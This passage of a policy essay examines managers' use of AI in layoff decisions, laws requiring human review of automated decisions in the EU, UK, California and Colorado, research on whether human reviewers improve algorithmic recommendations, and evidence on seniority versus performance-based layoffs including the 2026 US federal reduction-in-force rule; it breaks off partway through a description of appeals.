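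Two of the three researchers helped design the tool, but the study's choice of comparison is a larger problem. Wang and colleagues had cited a finding by Cheng and others that the scores alone would produce a 20-point racial gap in investigations. Rittenhouse and colleagues call that comparison purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to be used without human judgment. If so, their own results support combining a statistical score with human judgment. They don't show how well a language model would read the files and rank families by itself, much less employees.

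### How far managers already use AI in layoffs

Broad surveys of workplace software reveal little about layoffs. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), reports one survey in which algorithmic management affected 42.3% of EU workers and another in which only 14.5% of firms used it. The figures differ partly because the surveys counted different things. In the OECD survey, 14% of managers said their firms had tools for penalising poor performance, compared with 23% for rewarding good performance. The OECD's list of fifteen uses did not include layoffs.

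The figures on layoffs come from companies in the résumé business. Resume Builder's *Half of Managers Use AI To Determine Who Gets Promoted and Fired* reports on an online survey of 1,342 US managers in June 2025. Of those who used AI to manage staff, 66% used it in layoff decisions, or about 40% of everyone surveyed. ChatGPT was the most common main tool, so many of these managers probably used a general chatbot rather than software built for the purpose.

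ResumeTemplates.com commissioned *3 in 5 Managers Use AI to Decide Who Gets Laid Off* (2026), a July 2026 survey of 1,000 US managers at companies with more than 500 employees. The survey included only managers who already used AI in decisions about their staff, so the 59% who said they used it for layoffs do not represent managers in general. 43% said they had at least occasionally let AI make a layoff decision with no human review. That would be nearly three-quarters of those who use it for layoffs, which is high enough to raise doubts about how people understood the question.

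Even so, managers seem to be ahead of some vendors' forecasts. In Tech Times UK's *AI Is Coming for More Than Your Job* (2026), published in November, Michael Ioffe, chief executive of the vendor Arist, predicts that AI agents could recommend layoffs within years while executives keep the final say. Some managers already give AI much of the file. Among those in the July survey who used AI for layoffs, 31% had it consider frequent sick days or medical leave, and 14% had it consider age. Brandt's absences might lead one model to excuse the bad quarter and another to put Brandt on the list.

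## The case for a human decision-maker, and the laws that require one

Many people would object to a model deciding Brandt's case at all, whichever way it leaned. They would want a person to do it.

One reason to have a person decide is that somebody should have to answer for the harm. The firm is liable whether a manager or a model picks Brandt, but it can question a manager about the choice, and a manager who expects questions has a reason to take care. The sociologist Alexandra Kalev found that layoffs reduced diversity less where managers had to account for their choices, which is consistent with this argument. That pressure has no effect on a model, and if its ranking turns out badly, the employer can blame the vendor, who can blame the employer's data.

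Brandt may also want a hearing, partly to explain facts such as the operation behind the bad quarter. A language model could take those facts from a written statement, but people also want to be heard by someone who knows what losing a job is like. Solove and Matsumi argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2023) that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle. They reject the common argument that human judgment is so flawed that a machine must be an improvement.

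A human decision-maker can also show mercy, which means sparing someone a loss that the rule correctly imposes. This differs from Aristotle's equity, which corrects a rule that fits badly. When a benefits official forgives a late form, the government spends a little more. But if a manager spares Brandt in a layoff, Celik loses the job instead and could reasonably call it favouritism. Only someone with the power to cut fewer jobs can show mercy without putting a colleague out of work, and the manager who reviews the list rarely has that power.

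### Huq's search for a justification

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, considers four possible justifications for such a right and finds each inadequate, according to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*. The first is that human decisions might be more accurate across a population. The second is that individuals might have an interest in taking part in the decision and receiving reasons for it. The third is that machine decisions might be too poorly reasoned, or too little tailored to the individual, to be proper acts of a state. The fourth is that machine decisions might harm other people.

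All four arguments look weaker when the model is compared with officials as they actually work. An official who handles forty files a day gives nobody much of a hearing, and may record a reason that had little to do with the decision. Officials also treat claimants as typical members of a group. If a procedure lacks a hearing, an agency can add one and still use the model.

Huq would replace it with a court-enforceable right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". A score is calibrated if, among people given a 70% chance of some outcome, about 70% have it. Such a right could help a jobseeker whom an agency has scored for the risk of long-term unemployment. It would help Brandt very little, because a judgment about whom the firm needs least has no observable outcome to calibrate against. Huq was also writing about governments, not private employers.

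Calibration cannot provide mercy either, because a merciful official knowingly goes against an accurate prediction. The demand that someone answer for the harm is easier to meet, since an employer could require a named manager to defend the ranking in person even if that manager did not produce it.

The legal scholar Shany (2023) judges the proposed right to a human decision by whether it has what supporters of earlier new human rights offered: a moral claim, an analysis of the problem and broad political support. Legislators have taken an interest, but most have adopted protections weaker than a human decision.

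### The laws in December 2026

| Law | Status on December 5, 2026 | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | In force since 2018 | A human decision by default; under the main exceptions, review on request |
| EU: Platform Work Directive | National laws due December 2, 2026; four countries on time | A human decision on dismissal, and review on request |
| EU: AI Act, high-risk duties | Postponed to December 2, 2027 | Human oversight of the system, and notice |
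| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Automated-decision rules in force since February 2026 | Notice, and review on request |
| California: employment discrimination regulations | In force since October 2025 | None of these; existing discrimination law applies |
| California: privacy regulations | Apply from January 1, 2027 | Notice, and either an opt-out or a human appeal |
| California: SB 947 | Applies from July 1, 2027 | A human check before dismissal, and notice afterwards |
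| Colorado: SB 26-189 | Due to apply from January 1, 2027 | Notice, and review on request where "commercially reasonable" |

### Europe and Britain

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Dismissals and benefit cuts have such effects. The article makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

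The article covers simple software as well as complex software. If a program sorted staff by hiring date and sent dismissal letters to the last two people hired, the employer would need one of the article's exceptions.

An obvious way around Article 22 is to have a manager sign the list, so that the decision is no longer "solely" automated. European data protection authorities issued guidelines in 2018 under which the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. Tech Policy Press has criticised the law for offering no guidance on how to judge the quality of human review, which is a little unfair given those guidelines, although they do not bind courts.

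The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole in December 2023, in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a woman who was then refused a loan. The agency argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a vendor whose model ranks employees could be making the decision when managers nearly always follow its list. The ruling applies less directly to an employer that both scores and decides, because the court was concerned about a gap in protection when different companies do each.

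The court ruled on the right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The company could not simply give her a formula, but showing her how different data would have changed the result might be enough. If a company claims a trade secret, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to information. These rights do not require anyone to reconsider the decision.

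Only the Platform Work Directive flatly requires a human decision. It covers people who work through apps. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) puts their number in the EU at about 43 million. Under Article 10, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract. The platform must give the worker written reasons and, if the worker asks for a review, reply within two weeks. The people who oversee the software must have the authority to override it, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so.

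EU countries had until December 2, 2026 to write this into national law. *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported that the European Commission urged them that day to do so "swiftly, fully and effectively". Only four countries met the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026). Simet and Bacciarelli had listed three of them, Italy, Slovakia and Estonia, the day before, and the fourth appears to be Lithuania, based on *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026). Workers generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until their country has legislated, so couriers in the other 23 countries still have to rely on Article 22, with all its exceptions.

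The EU's AI Act regulates the system more than the individual decision, and does not require a person to make each decision. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI used in decisions to terminate employment, and AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke essential benefits. Developers must design such systems so that people can oversee and override them. Employers must assign this oversight to staff with the necessary competence and authority, and must tell workers before using the system.

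These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. An amending regulation that came into force six days earlier extended the deadlines, as the law firm Cooley explains. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the new date for the listed uses as December 2, 2027, and The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that these uses include AI used in employment.

Britain inherited Article 22 and then loosened it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, an organisation may generally automate significant decisions if it tells the person, lets them respond and contest the result, and provides human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records, so an employer whose model reads sick notes could not rely on the general permission. A decision counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". The regulator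 consulted on draft guidance about this until May 29, 2026. As the website Tech Jacks Solutions interprets it, a person who rubber-stamps an output would not meet the standard.

### California

Mondaq notes that California finalised two separate sets of AI regulations in 2025. The set for employers, issued by the state's Civil Rights Council, took effect on October 1, 2025. It clarifies that existing discrimination law covers automated systems and requires employers to keep the relevant records for four years. An employer may still let software choose whom to dismiss, without telling anyone, as long as the choice does not unlawfully discriminate.

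The other set comes from the state's privacy agency, and *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares it with Colorado's law. The agency's rules apply to a system that "substantially replaces" human decision-making. A business can avoid that description by involving a person who understands the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. Otherwise, the business must notify people in advance and offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a human who can overturn the result. Small firms that handle little personal data are exempt.

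SB 7, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, would have gone further. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on October 13, 2025, calling its rules overly broad, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, tried again with SB 947, which passed the Senate 28 to 10 and the Assembly 53 to 14, according to a California State Senate press release. Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026, and its sponsor, the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), declared victory.

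Under the text of *SB 947* (CalMatters, 2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If the employer relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the output, and the employer must drop it if that person cannot do so or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employee then receives a notice that the system was used, with a human contact, and may ask for a description of their own data.

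For a layoff, the standard for corroboration is weak. The reviewer may use the same data that went into the system. A reviewer who opens Brandt's file and sees the same low output figures has arguably corroborated the model's assessment of Brandt without learning whether Celik's figures are lower. Brandt also has no right to see how colleagues compared.

The legislature also narrowed the bill. Earlier versions would have given workers a copy of their last twelve months of data, covered workers whom a platform deactivates, and let individuals sue. The final version leaves enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation, which is little to a firm cutting hundreds of jobs. It does help employees in cases under the human-check rules, because once someone has shown that the employer used such a system, the employer has to prove that it did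 not primarily rely on it, or that it complied.

Most mechanical rules probably fall outside SB 947, which covers systems derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, and exempts calculators and databases. An employer that used a program to sort its staff by hiring date would not need a human check under this law, but the same program could breach Article 22 in Europe. California's choice makes some sense if review is meant to catch errors that employees cannot find for themselves, but less if it is meant to ensure that a person takes responsibility.

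### Colorado

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but never put it into effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement on May 14, 2026, and a pending lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay the new law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers employment and public benefits, among other fields. An organisation whose system "materially influences" a decision must say so beforehand. If the person loses out, it has thirty days to explain the system's role. The person may then ask for human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". (The employment clause refers to opportunities that create an employment relationship, which suits hiring better than layoffs, though the Act's definition of an adverse outcome includes decisions that terminate an opportunity.)

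Its definition of meaningful human review is among the most demanding in these laws. The reviewer must be trained for the task, have authority to override the decision, consider the primary evidence, and not default to the system's output. The reviewer must also be able to find out the system's limitations and the principal factors behind the result.

Two exclusions weaken the Act. People can correct wrong facts, but not opinions, predictions or scores. If Owens worked in Colorado under a similar private scheme, Owens could correct a clerk's typing error but not the manager's score of 3. The Act also leaves out tools that only summarise information for a human. A model that condensed Brandt's file into a paragraph and omitted the email about the operation could determine the outcome without producing a ranking.

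The attorney general has to fill in the details by January 1, 2027. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require organisations to give specific reasons. A notice could not cite only "internal standards or policies", and if a score was a principal reason, the notice would have to include the score and the data behind it. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* reports that the draft would bar reviewers from using the automated tool to help them and would presume in favour of review where someone loses access to basic needs. That presumption would matter more to benefit claimants than to most laid-off employees.

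The draft also stresses the reviewer's independence, according to the employment law firm Ogletree Deakins. SIFMA (2026), which represents the securities industry, replied that competence and authority should matter, not organisational separation. That objection is reasonable for a small firm, where the only other person who understands the job may be the manager who ran the ranking. But a competent reviewer is not much help to Brandt if they report to whoever ordered the cuts.

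By October the department had revised the draft but kept the January start date. It offered businesses only an assurance that enforcement would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects that this assurance is not binding. The privacy group EPIC, by contrast, objects that the law exempts many likely users of these systems and gives individuals no right to sue.

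### Whether reviewers improve the result

All these review rights assume that a person who looks at a machine's recommendation will catch its mistakes and leave its good answers alone. Researchers have tested this assumption mostly in hiring and criminal justice.

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for low-skill service jobs. The test graded applicants green, yellow or red, and managers remained free to ignore it. After the firms adopted the test, new hires stayed about 15% longer. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one was available. Among managers with similar applicants, each increase of one standard deviation in the exception rate went with stays about 5% shorter. If managers were using knowledge that the test lacked, more exceptions should have gone with longer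 stays. Green applicants whom managers first passed over and hired later also tended to stay longer than the yellow applicants chosen ahead of them.

Length of stay is a narrow measure of a good hire, although it matters to firms with such high turnover. The larger difference from a layoff is that these managers were judging strangers. A manager who has worked with Brandt for nine years knows far more than an interviewer does, but has also had much longer to develop a grudge.

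In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024) examined felony sentencing in Virginia. In 2002 the state began giving judges risk scores for people convicted of certain nonviolent crimes. Legislators had hoped to divert the lowest-risk quarter of these offenders from prison, but judges could disregard the scores. Stevenson and Doleac compared sentences and reoffending before and after the change, and also compared defendants just above and below the low-risk cutoff. Judges responded to the scores by giving longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. However, Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

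Part of the explanation is that judges were lenient with young defendants, who are among the most likely to reoffend. This was a mistake as a prediction, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because young people are less culpable, so the judges may have been pursuing an aim that the score left out. Their leniency is the best evidence here that human discretion sometimes leads to mercy. It also shows that reviewers, like rules, are hard to evaluate without an agreed aim.

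Some human reviewers can do better than an algorithm even when reviewers do worse on average. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured how well individual bail judges did when they overrode an algorithm. In those cases, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness, apparently because they used relevant information the algorithm lacked and reacted less to striking but uninformative events.

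Those studies concern people who overrule a reasonably good tool, but reviewers may also follow a bad one. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose among job candidates for 16 occupations. The candidates' résumés were equally good but signalled different races. Some participants saw AI recommendations that favoured one race, with levels of bias modelled on real systems. Without AI, or with unbiased recommendations, people chose candidates of each race at equal rates. With biased recommendations, they favoured the same group as the system, up to 90% of the time when the bias was severe. Some did so even though they thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant.

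This experiment most closely resembles a manager checking a language model's list, and its results are discouraging. But the recommendations were simulated, and the participants had no stake in the outcome, answered to no one, and knew nothing about the candidates beyond what was on the page.

Experienced staff with their own information have done better. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a period when a technical fault in Allegheny County's child-protection tool caused it to show staff some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, although nobody had told them of the fault and overriding the tool could require a supervisor's approval. They could compare the score with the caller's allegations and the family's records. A reviewer who has only the model's output and its explanation has no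 other information to check them against.

### What separates a review from a signature

Nevada's plan for unemployment appeals shows how an agency can keep a human in the process but leave that person little to do. AUSPUBLAW (2025), an Australian public law blog, quotes the journalist Todd Feathers's description of the plan, in which an AI system reads the hearing transcript and evidence and drafts a ruling. The aim is to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. A referee must then either sign the draft or revise it, and the department investigates any discrepancy between the two versions.

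Five minutes is not enough time to read a transcript. If a firm lays off 300 people, reviewing each case for five minutes takes 25 hours, while reviewing each for three hours takes 900 hours, or nearly six months of one person's full-time work. The longer review adds to the firm's expenses, but the amount is small compared with 300 salaries.

Nevada's procedure also makes disagreeing with the software more work than agreeing, because disagreement triggers an investigation. The investigation may be a sensible way to find faults in the software, but it gives a referee with a long queue a reason to sign. The Platform Work Directive handles this better by protecting people who override the system. Without such protection, formal authority to override means little. An Amsterdam appeal court had already found in 2023 that human involvement in some Uber deactivations was little more than symbolic.

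The reviewer also needs the original file, because a summary by the same model may leave out the same facts. In a layoff, the reviewer needs the files of everyone near the cutoff. The reviewer should probably form a view before seeing the model's ranking, because Wilson's participants readily adopted the system's preferences, although their experiment did not test that remedy.

Finally, the employer should record how often reviewers change a result, and why. A reversal rate near zero could mean that the model is excellent or that nobody is reading the files. An employer can find out which by planting known errors in a few cases. The fault in Allegheny County accidentally created a similar test. Records for each reviewer would also help identify people who, like some of the bail judges, improve results when they override the model. SIFMA wants ordinary business records to satisfy Colorado's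 documentation rule, but those records may not include this information.

If the reviewer spares Brandt, Celik needs a review just as careful, by someone who has not already decided that Brandt should stay.

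## Whom seniority rules keep and whom they remove

Under last in, first out, the firm would lay off Adler, who joined last, and would avoid any argument about Brandt's sick parent or Celik's marriage because only hiring dates count. It would lay off Adler even if Adler were the best worker of the four. In most jobs nobody can say how often the rule removes the best worker, since the only measure of good work is a manager's opinion. Teaching is a partial exception because pupils sit standardised tests, and US school districts laid off many teachers after the 2008 financial crisis.

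Most of those layoffs went by seniority. Kraft (2015), in *Teacher Layoffs, Teacher Quality, and Student Achievement*, reports that 75 of the 100 districts in one national database used seniority in 2010. Unions and state legislatures had adopted it widely from the 1970s to stop discrimination and nepotism. Factory workers had wanted it for a similar reason, to restrain foremen.

### Teachers ranked by hiring date and by test results

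A value-added score estimates how much a teacher contributes to pupils' test results. A statistical model predicts each pupil's result, mainly from earlier results, and the teacher's score is the average difference between the actual and predicted results. If the model predicts an average of 60 points and the class averages 63, the teacher's score is 3 points. Researchers usually convert the points into standard deviations, which measure how widely pupils' results vary.

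Donald Boyd and colleagues used these scores in a 2011 simulation of layoffs among fourth- and fifth-grade teachers in New York City. They assumed the city had to cut 5% of its spending on these teachers' salaries. It would have to dismiss about 7% of the teachers if it went by seniority, and about 5% if it went by value-added score.

Seniority rules require more layoffs to save the same amount, because new teachers earn less. Suppose 1,000 teachers earn $70,000 on average and the newest earn $50,000. Cutting payroll by 5% saves $3.5 million, which takes 50 layoffs at the average salary or 70 at the newest teachers' salary. The same is true wherever pay rises with service, even if the newest staff are just as good as their colleagues.

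The value-added list and the seniority list shared only about 13% of their names. The typical teacher on the value-added list was less effective than the typical teacher on the seniority list by about 0.26 standard deviations of pupil achievement, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 40th.

But the value-added list was bound to look better in the simulation, because Boyd and colleagues picked the teachers with the lowest scores and then used the same scores to measure how weak those teachers were. Some of them had probably just had a bad year or a difficult class. In later years only part of the gap between the two lists remained, as one would expect from a noisy measure. For example, if 40% of a low score carried over to the next year and the teachers on the seniority list were about average, a gap of 0.26 would shrink to about 0.10.

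Dan Goldhaber and Roddy Theobald studied the layoff notices that more than 2,000 teachers in Washington State received over two school years. Seniority was the strongest predictor of who received a notice, although teachers in shortage subjects such as mathematics and special education were less at risk than others with the same seniority. Kraft notes that, on average, the teachers who received notices were no less effective than those who did not.

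### What happened when a district could choose

Charlotte-Mecklenburg, a large school district in North Carolina, laid off teachers without a seniority rule. The state bans collective bargaining, so no union contract set the order of layoffs. The district used enrolment forecasts to decide how many posts each school would lose. Principals then chose which grades or subjects to cut, and district officials chose which teachers to lay off, considering job performance, qualifications and length of service. The district laid off 1,087 teachers in the summers of 2009 and 2010, though it soon rehired about a third of them.

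Kraft found that the district mostly laid off teachers with less than four years' service. It was also more likely to select teachers who had retired and come back, lacked a full licence, joined after the school year began, or had poor ratings from their principals. It did not lay off its most expensive veterans across the board, though critics of discretion might expect a district in this position to do so.

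Kraft then compared grades within the same school, some of which had lost a teacher. Mathematics results fell by 0.05 to 0.11 standard deviations more when a grade lost an effective teacher (at the 75th percentile) than when it lost an ineffective one (at the 25th). A drop of that size would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to between the 46th and 48th. The departing teacher's seniority made little difference. The comparison assumes that pupils entering the affected grades were not already different, and Kraft's checks support this.

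These results are more convincing than the New York simulation because they show what happened to pupils after real teachers left. They also support managers' opinions to some extent, since the pattern held when Kraft measured effectiveness by principals' ratings instead of value-added scores, which the district had not used. However, Kraft averaged each teacher's ratings over several years, so many probably dated from before anyone expected layoffs. Principals might rate differently if they knew the ratings would decide who kept a job.

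Kraft concludes that districts should have discretion, partly because simulated layoffs that used both principals' ratings and value-added scores worked better than layoffs that used only one. This result is a good argument against ranking by a single number but a weaker one for discretion, since a points scheme could combine the same two measures. However, such a scheme would leave out many staff, because districts can calculate value-added scores for only a minority of teachers.

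Seniority rules can also concentrate layoffs in particular schools. A school staffed mainly by new teachers may lose much of its faculty at once, and the district may then fill the vacancies with veterans who did not want to transfer.

### Managers in 327 workplaces

In *How You Downsize Is Who You Downsize*, Kalev (2014) studied which groups of workers lose their jobs in layoffs at 327 private US workplaces that had at some point cut more than 10% of their staff. Kalev combined annual government records of managers' sex and race from 1971 to 2002 with a 2002 survey on how each workplace had chosen whom to lay off. The study compared each workplace with itself before and after the cut, which ruled out stable differences between workplaces, such as a long-standing sexist culture, as an explanation for the results.

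Under a position rule, the employer chooses which posts to eliminate, and the people in them leave. A tenure rule keeps the longest-serving managers, and an evaluation rule uses individual performance reviews. The table gives Kalev's estimates as percentage changes in the odds that a manager belongs to each group. The first row shows the effect of a layoff without formal rules, and the other rows show how much each rule added to or subtracted from that effect.

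| Layoff rule | White men | White women | Black managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No formal rule | +22% | −11% | −5%* |
| Position | +16% | −16% | −12% |
| Tenure | −1%* | −12% | about 0* |
| Performance evaluation | −8% | +9% | about 0* |

(An asterisk marks an estimate that is not statistically distinguishable from zero.)

The effects compound, so under a tenure rule the odds that a manager was a white woman fell by about 22% in total. If white women had been 20% of managers beforehand, they would have been about 16% afterwards. Under an evaluation rule, the total fall was only about 3%, although white men's share of managers still rose.

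In Kalev's study, tenure rules reduced diversity by hurting white women. They did no additional harm to Black managers, whereas position rules hurt both groups. Women and minorities had entered management late and often held posts in support functions such as human resources, which companies tend to cut first. One manager told Kalev that the women in his firm had the right skills but were in the group the firm did not keep.

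The first row needs some caution. It describes layoffs with no formal rule or legal review, at workplaces with no affirmative action plan or oversight and no past discrimination charges or compliance reviews. Only 6 of the 327 workplaces fitted that description, so Kalev's statistical model estimated much of the baseline from other cases. The sample also consisted of fairly large, stable firms that survived until 2002, and human resources managers described earlier layoffs from memory. The results don't directly apply to shop-floor workers, for whom unions and occupational segregation might matter more, or to workplaces today.

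### Who has to answer for the list

Unlike layoffs by tenure, layoffs by evaluation did not reduce diversity. This is surprising because earlier studies had found that white male managers tend to give women and minorities lower ratings than white men who perform equally well. Kalev suggests that accountability prevented a reduction, because an employer can trace an evaluation to the person who made it, whereas a manager who applies a tenure rule can point to the rule.

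Kalev did not measure this cause directly and had no access to the evaluations. The best evidence for it comes from layoffs that involved lawyers. In workplaces with their own legal department, which nearly always reviewed the layoffs, tenure rules did not reduce the share of white women, and position rules did not reduce the share of Black managers. Reviews by outside lawyers had no measurable effect. In later interviews, executives described some attention to diversity in 22 of the 24 layoffs that involved a lawyer, and a purely technical process in all eight that did not. Some executives drew up a list, counted the women and minorities on it, and went ahead only if the numbers looked acceptable.

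Other results in the study suggest that evaluations did little by themselves. If they made executives feel accountable, adding them to a position or tenure rule should have softened the rule's effects, but Kalev found no such softening. Where there was no legal department, layoffs by evaluation did not differ significantly from informal layoffs for any group. The check on the finished list therefore seems to have mattered more than the use of individual evaluations.

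A language model's evaluation would probably lack the accountability that Kalev describes. It could be as individual as a manager's review, but an executive could cite it to justify a decision as easily as a seniority list. Naming a manager to defend the ranking would restore some accountability only if that manager has read the files and can change the ranking.

An in-house legal review would be easier to keep, because lawyers can count the people on any list, however it was produced. But the review helped in Kalev's study because executives then departed from the formal rule. One of them, describing efforts to maintain diversity after seniority-based decisions, said "we kept it as subjective as we could". This may have protected some women who would otherwise have lost their jobs, but it also meant that colleagues could no longer rely on the seniority order they had expected.

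### Sweden's exemption for small firms

In Sweden, last in, first out is the legal default, although employers and unions can agree on a different order. Since January 2001, employers with ten or fewer workers have been able to exempt two of them from this rule. Economists could therefore compare these firms with slightly larger ones, which still had to follow the old rule.

In a 2010 paper, David von Below and Peter Skogman Thoursie found that hires and departures both rose by about 5% in small firms relative to larger ones, while total employment did not change. They argued that firms had clearly reacted but that the effects were not overwhelmingly large. That seems right for a change that let a firm of ten protect a fifth of its staff.

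Sebastian Butschek and Jan Sauermann later found that small firms also became less selective in hiring. Using measures such as military test scores, they estimated that the minimum quality of new hires fell by about 5% of a standard deviation, and attributed about half of this to less selective hiring. Firms have less reason to avoid risky hires when they can more easily dismiss the ones who turn out badly. Seniority protection may therefore keep employers from hiring some applicants they would otherwise have tried.

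Carl Magnus Bjuggren estimated in 2018 that the exemption raised labour productivity in small firms by roughly 2% to 3%. This could reflect better choices about whom to keep, harder work by people who could no longer rely on their hiring date, or both. Martin Olsson found in 2009 that sickness absence fell by more than 13% at the exempted workplaces because workers changed their behaviour, not because the mix of workers changed. Some people may have stopped taking days off they did not need. Others may have gone to work ill because they feared that absences would count against them, a reasonable fear for someone with Brandt's record.

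These studies compare a seniority rule with a weaker one, in very small firms where the owner usually knows everyone. They do not show what would happen if a large employer abandoned the rule or had software choose the exceptions. Sweden loosened the rule further in October 2022, and employers of any size can now exempt three workers.

### The new order for US federal layoffs

The US government has made a much bigger change. Under its old regulations, an agency first sorted employees by tenure group, with career staff ahead of those who had not yet reached career status. Within each group, veterans with a serious service-connected disability came first, then other veterans, then everyone else. The agency then ranked the employees in each of these subgroups by length of service, plus extra years for good performance ratings. A 5 earned 20 years of credit, a 4 earned 16 and a 3 earned 12. The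 agency averaged the credits for the last three ratings and rounded up.

An employee with perfect ratings could therefore gain at most eight years of service over one rated 3 every time. Under the rule that took effect on September 2, 2026, agencies rank employees by rating points plus veterans' points and use tenure subgroup and length of service only to break ties.

Suppose an agency must dismiss Hale or Ortiz at the end of October 2026. Both are career employees in the same kind of job, and neither is a veteran.

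| | Hale | Ortiz |
|---|---|---|
| Hired | October 2001 | October 2021 |
| Last three ratings | 4, 4, 4 | 5, 4, 4 |
| Old system | 25 + 16 = 41 years | 5 + 18 = 23 years |
| New system | 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 points | 7 + 5 + 5 = 17 points |
| Who goes under the old system | | Ortiz |
| Who goes under the new system | Hale | |

One step on one rating now outweighs twenty years of service. If Ortiz had been rated 4 instead of 5, Ortiz and Hale would tie at 15 points, and Hale would stay because of longer service.

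The change also weakens veterans' preference. Under the old system, a veteran in Ortiz's position would have ranked ahead of Hale whatever their ratings. Now most veterans get 3 points, equal to one and a half steps on a single rating. In OPM's example of six employees, the old order would have removed Nguyen, who had not reached career status. The new rule instead removes Owens, who would have ranked third under the old order, and ranks Rivera first, up from fourth.

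A single rating matters even more when it is the only one an agency has for an employee, because the new rule multiplies its points by three, as Kupor explains. A recent hire with a single 5 therefore gets the maximum of 21 points and outranks any non-veteran with a 4 among their last three ratings. An employee with no ratings receives the most common rating on the scale for that type of position.

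Agencies can also avoid ranking some people. Employees in an initial probationary period and political appointees under Schedule C do not compete, and an agency may keep one of them while it releases a career employee. If an agency abolishes every position in a competitive area (the unit within which employees compete) within 180 days, it does not have to draw up a ranking. The agency then chooses which unit to close, much as employers do under the position rules in Kalev's study.

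### The case for the change and the fear of slanted ratings

In *Reduction in Force* (2026), the official notice of the final rule, OPM says that putting performance ahead of tenure makes layoffs more efficient and merit-based. In its *Comments on Office of Personnel Management Reduction in Force proposed rule* (2026), the nonpartisan Partnership for Public Service called the old framework outdated and welcomed the greater weight on performance, though it had reservations about other provisions.

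The evidence on teachers also somewhat supports the change, since principals' ratings identified teachers whose departure hurt pupils more. But Charlotte-Mecklenburg's officials considered ratings alongside other criteria, while under the federal formula a small difference in ratings can decide who is kept.

Critics worry about who controls the ratings. A comment published by Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group, argues that Congress required objective layoff procedures to limit favouritism and pretext. The law tells agencies to give "due effect" to tenure, veterans' preference, length of service and performance, and the comment objects to ranking recent ratings above tenure and service. A manager who wanted to remove Hale would have needed a long run of bad ratings under the old system, but under the new one may only need to give a favoured colleague a single rating of 5.

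The government also changed how it rates employees that same summer. Since August 6, OPM has been able to require and enforce a standard distribution of ratings (Kupor, *Issuance of Regulations on Performance Appraisal*, 2026). In September it capped high ratings at 40%, calling this "a ceiling, not a target" (Federal News Network, *OPM sets 40% cap on high performance ratings for federal employees*, 2026).

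OPM says it needs to end inflated ratings, and a formula that ranks people by rating works badly if nearly everyone has a 5. However, a cap on high ratings could produce large ties at lower ratings. If most of a unit gets three 3s, they all have 9 points before any veterans' preference, and their ranking will still depend on tenure and service.

The appraisal rule also ended employees' right to challenge a rating through a union grievance or arbitration, according to FEDmanager's *Unions Sue to Stop OPM’s New Federal Employee Rating, Suitability Rules*. Employees therefore lost one of the main ways to correct their ratings just as ratings began to count for much more in layoffs.

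### Appeals to the agency that wrote the rule

Until September, a federal employee could appeal a layoff to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent body. For notices issued since September 2, appeals go to OPM. OPM's *Reduction in Force Appeals Frequently Asked Questions* sets out how they work:

1. The employee files within 30 days after the layoff takes effect.
2. The employing agency has 30 days to respond, and must give the employee its full record, apart from material it may lawfully withhold.
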